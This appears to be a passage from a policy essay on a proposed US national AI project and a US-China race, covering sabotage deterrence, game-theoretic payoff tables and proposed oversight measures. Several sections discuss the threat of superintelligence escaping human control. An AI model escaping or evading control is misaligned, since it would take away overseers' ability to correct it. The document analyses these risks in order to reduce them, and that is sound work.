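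Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raise a harder problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or refuses and suffers sabotage, so it may as well refuse and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a racing state would have to spend heavily on defenses, and that each small act of sabotage would show how seriously its rivals took the matter. That might deter a cautious government, but to stop a determined one, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the program, and carrying out that threat could start a war.

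Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would sabotage the American effort and delay it by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together, these estimates give about a 25% chance that China would sabotage the effort and the United States would back down. They also imply a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that the United States would press on after the sabotage. These are one researcher's judgments, but 17% is a large risk for a program meant to improve national security.

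The critics' arguments therefore weaken MAIM more as a way of keeping the peace than as an objection to the Commission, because a race becomes more dangerous if sabotage fails to deter anyone. The danger does not depend on AI actually giving a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues point out that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis. Such fears would be hard to calm because a government cannot count a rival's AI capabilities the way it can count missiles.

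Researchers at RAND, including two who co-wrote that commentary, have also looked for ways to make coming second less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience, so that a country could ride out the transition instead of joining an all-out race. If the strategy worked, being first would no longer be decisive.

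### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman grant the assumptions behind the case for racing, namely that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with survival. They argue that if these assumptions were true, a race would be self-defeating.

Katzke and Futerman argue that if China can steal the results of a US project, it will keep up and the project will gain little. If China cannot steal them, it has a reason to attack before the project is finished. They consider three ways to avoid this and think none of them helps. China might not understand what is at stake, but then it would not be racing. The United States might try to hide the project, but it would be too big to hide. China might expect to win, but then the race would be close, and neither side would have time for safety.

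Katzke and Futerman make a similar argument about control. One country could get far ahead of all others only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave less time to learn how to control it. Losing control would also be most dangerous with an AI that could defeat any army. They take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it would be more likely and more serious if the assumptions behind the case for racing were true.

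They conclude that both countries would prefer mutual restraint. The payoff table below uses their numbers as an illustration, with higher numbers better and the American payoff first. (Their own table fits their explanation only if the payoff of the player named in the column comes first.)

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **United States races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

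If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by holding back and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each country does best by doing what the other does, a situation game theorists call a trust dilemma. In the better-known prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so a promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement.

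How much trust is enough? Let *p* be the chance that China holds back. The United States should hold back if

10*p* > 2*p* + (1 − *p*),

which is true whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still make an agreement work.

But the result depends heavily on the numbers. In their table, being left behind is only one point worse than a joint race, which is odd if falling behind could cost a country its independence. If being left behind scored −50 instead of 0, the United States would need to be 86% sure that China would not race. If a joint race also scored −40, the required confidence would fall to 56%. In either case, inspections would have to be much better.

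The payoff for racing alone matters even more. Katzke and Futerman set it low because they expect a lone racer to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. An official who expected none of these might value it at 12, which would turn the table into a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman would answer that an advantage decisive enough to be worth winning would also give China reason to fight to prevent it. That is a good objection, though the official could still believe that a Chinese attack would fail.

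They also give an example in which racing is rational. In the example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Both outcomes are equally bad, so the United States should build. If an agreement lowered the chance of a Chinese project to 5%, it should hold back. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses its own formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

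Katzke and Futerman's argument that an agreement could be verified has weakened since 2024. They expected a superintelligence project to need the largest data centers, which satellites can spot, but conceded that better algorithms could change this. The modest training runs behind most of Anthropic's 2026 models suggest that this may be happening. If superintelligence needed no larger run than those, inspectors would have trouble telling the project from ordinary commercial work, and so would a government looking for something to sabotage.

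A supporter of racing can reply that AGI would be very useful but not decisive, so China would have little reason to attack. But in that case the United States could also accept coming second and would not need a crash program.

### Two untested assumptions

Nobody has tested whether being first would be decisive or whether developers could control the AI. The case for a race changes a great deal with the answers:

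| | Developers can control the AI | Developers cannot control the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Being first is decisive** | Winning is worth the most, but rivals have the strongest reason to attack | The winner loses too |
| **Being first is not decisive** | Coming second is tolerable, and a country gains mainly by using AI well | Hurrying adds danger for little gain |

The Commission's case depends on two assumptions, that being first is decisive and that developers can control the AI. Even if both are correct, the United States would still have to get through the race without a war. The evidence about Chinese policy and the companies' spending does not depend on either assumption.

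### Avoiding a national project or making one safer

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a project in which the US government races to build advanced AI and then takes control of AI development worldwide. Both work at MIRI, and they expect superintelligence built with present methods to escape human control by default. They list seven things that the project would have to do:

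- keep its lead over other countries;
- keep advanced AI away from terrorists;
- avoid war;
- overcome any limits in hardware or software;
- avoid building misaligned AI that escapes control;
- turn better AI into a decisive advantage over other countries;
- prevent failures of government, such as an authoritarian seizure of power.

The Commission's recommendation covers the lead and, through its funding and priority orders, hardware, but none of the other tasks. Several of the tasks also conflict. A project that slows down to check for misalignment loses some of its lead, and one that turns its lead into dominance makes war more likely.

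Barnett and Scher rate four approaches by how much of each danger they involve:

| Approach | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International ability to halt AI, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

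Barnett and Scher think a national project would do better than private companies only at preventing misuse, because one organization could guard its models more easily than many could. Eli Lifland viewed a national project more favorably, but he assumed the government would use its lead to slow down, whereas Barnett and Scher describe a project that keeps racing. Their rating for loss of control depends on how hard they think alignment is, so a reader who expects alignment to be easy would lower that rating for every approach, but would not change the rating for war.

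Hastings-Woodhouse proposes seven safety features in case the government goes ahead anyway. The features, based partly on interviews with experts, are a system for reporting dangers, rules for pausing, an independent board, audits and risk monitoring, a division to follow foreign projects, a team working on ways to verify treaties, and limits on letting AI do the research.

Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and also whenever they increased effective computing power by a set amount or a model showed an ability on a list of dangerous ones. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government created in 1959 to rush urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time to the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Employees could also raise objections anonymously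 through a representative, and someone would have to resolve them.

Prompt reports help only if somebody is willing to stop. Leaders who think China is about to win will be tempted to ignore their own rules for pausing, so the board is probably the most important of the seven. Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to give the board legal power to block new training runs. A president in a hurry could not simply waive that power, though loyal appointees might never use it.

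The two papers have similar positions. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to be able to give up if it cannot make AGI safe, and to prepare for an international agreement from the start. Barnett and Scher include questions about how a national project could go well and how it could change course. Either paper would be a better starting point for a bill than the 2024 recommendation.

### Gibbons on nuclear comparisons

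Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that comparisons with nuclear weapons are leading AI policy astray. The essay examines three comparisons, involving command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project itself, and concludes that the US government needs space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

Gibbons finds the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI partly useful for thinking about who controls them, because in both cases one person has too much power. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide alone to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. But nuclear weapons have no equivalent of a public release. A warhead does its damage at once and on the president's order, while a released model does its damage later, through strangers who use it to make a bioweapon or attack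 a power grid.

This objection applies to the text of the Commission's recommendation, which does not assign anyone to approve a release. The problem Gibbons describes would remain if companies kept that decision, and a government takeover might move the decision from one chief executive to one president. The objection barely applies to the Genesis Mission's main work, scientific models for fusion or RNA, although the department's plan for open models raises a smaller version of it.

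The Commission's program would have produced a system that could act on its own, but its text does not require anyone to test that system. The Genesis order at least requires vetting and security rules for outside users, though these protect data and facilities and would not stop a misaligned model.

The Commission adopted the substance of the Manhattan Project comparison as well as the name, so objections to treating AI as a race for a weapon apply to the proposal itself. For Genesis, they apply mostly to the rhetoric. Gibbons cites Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025, nine months before Trump signed the Genesis order to apply AI to science.

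On 29 September 2026, the day Gibbons's essay appeared, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and gave regulators 60 days to define the term, according to *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'*. The order moved official language further from official programs. Because of it, the Energy Department's October announcement described models of RNA as "SI".
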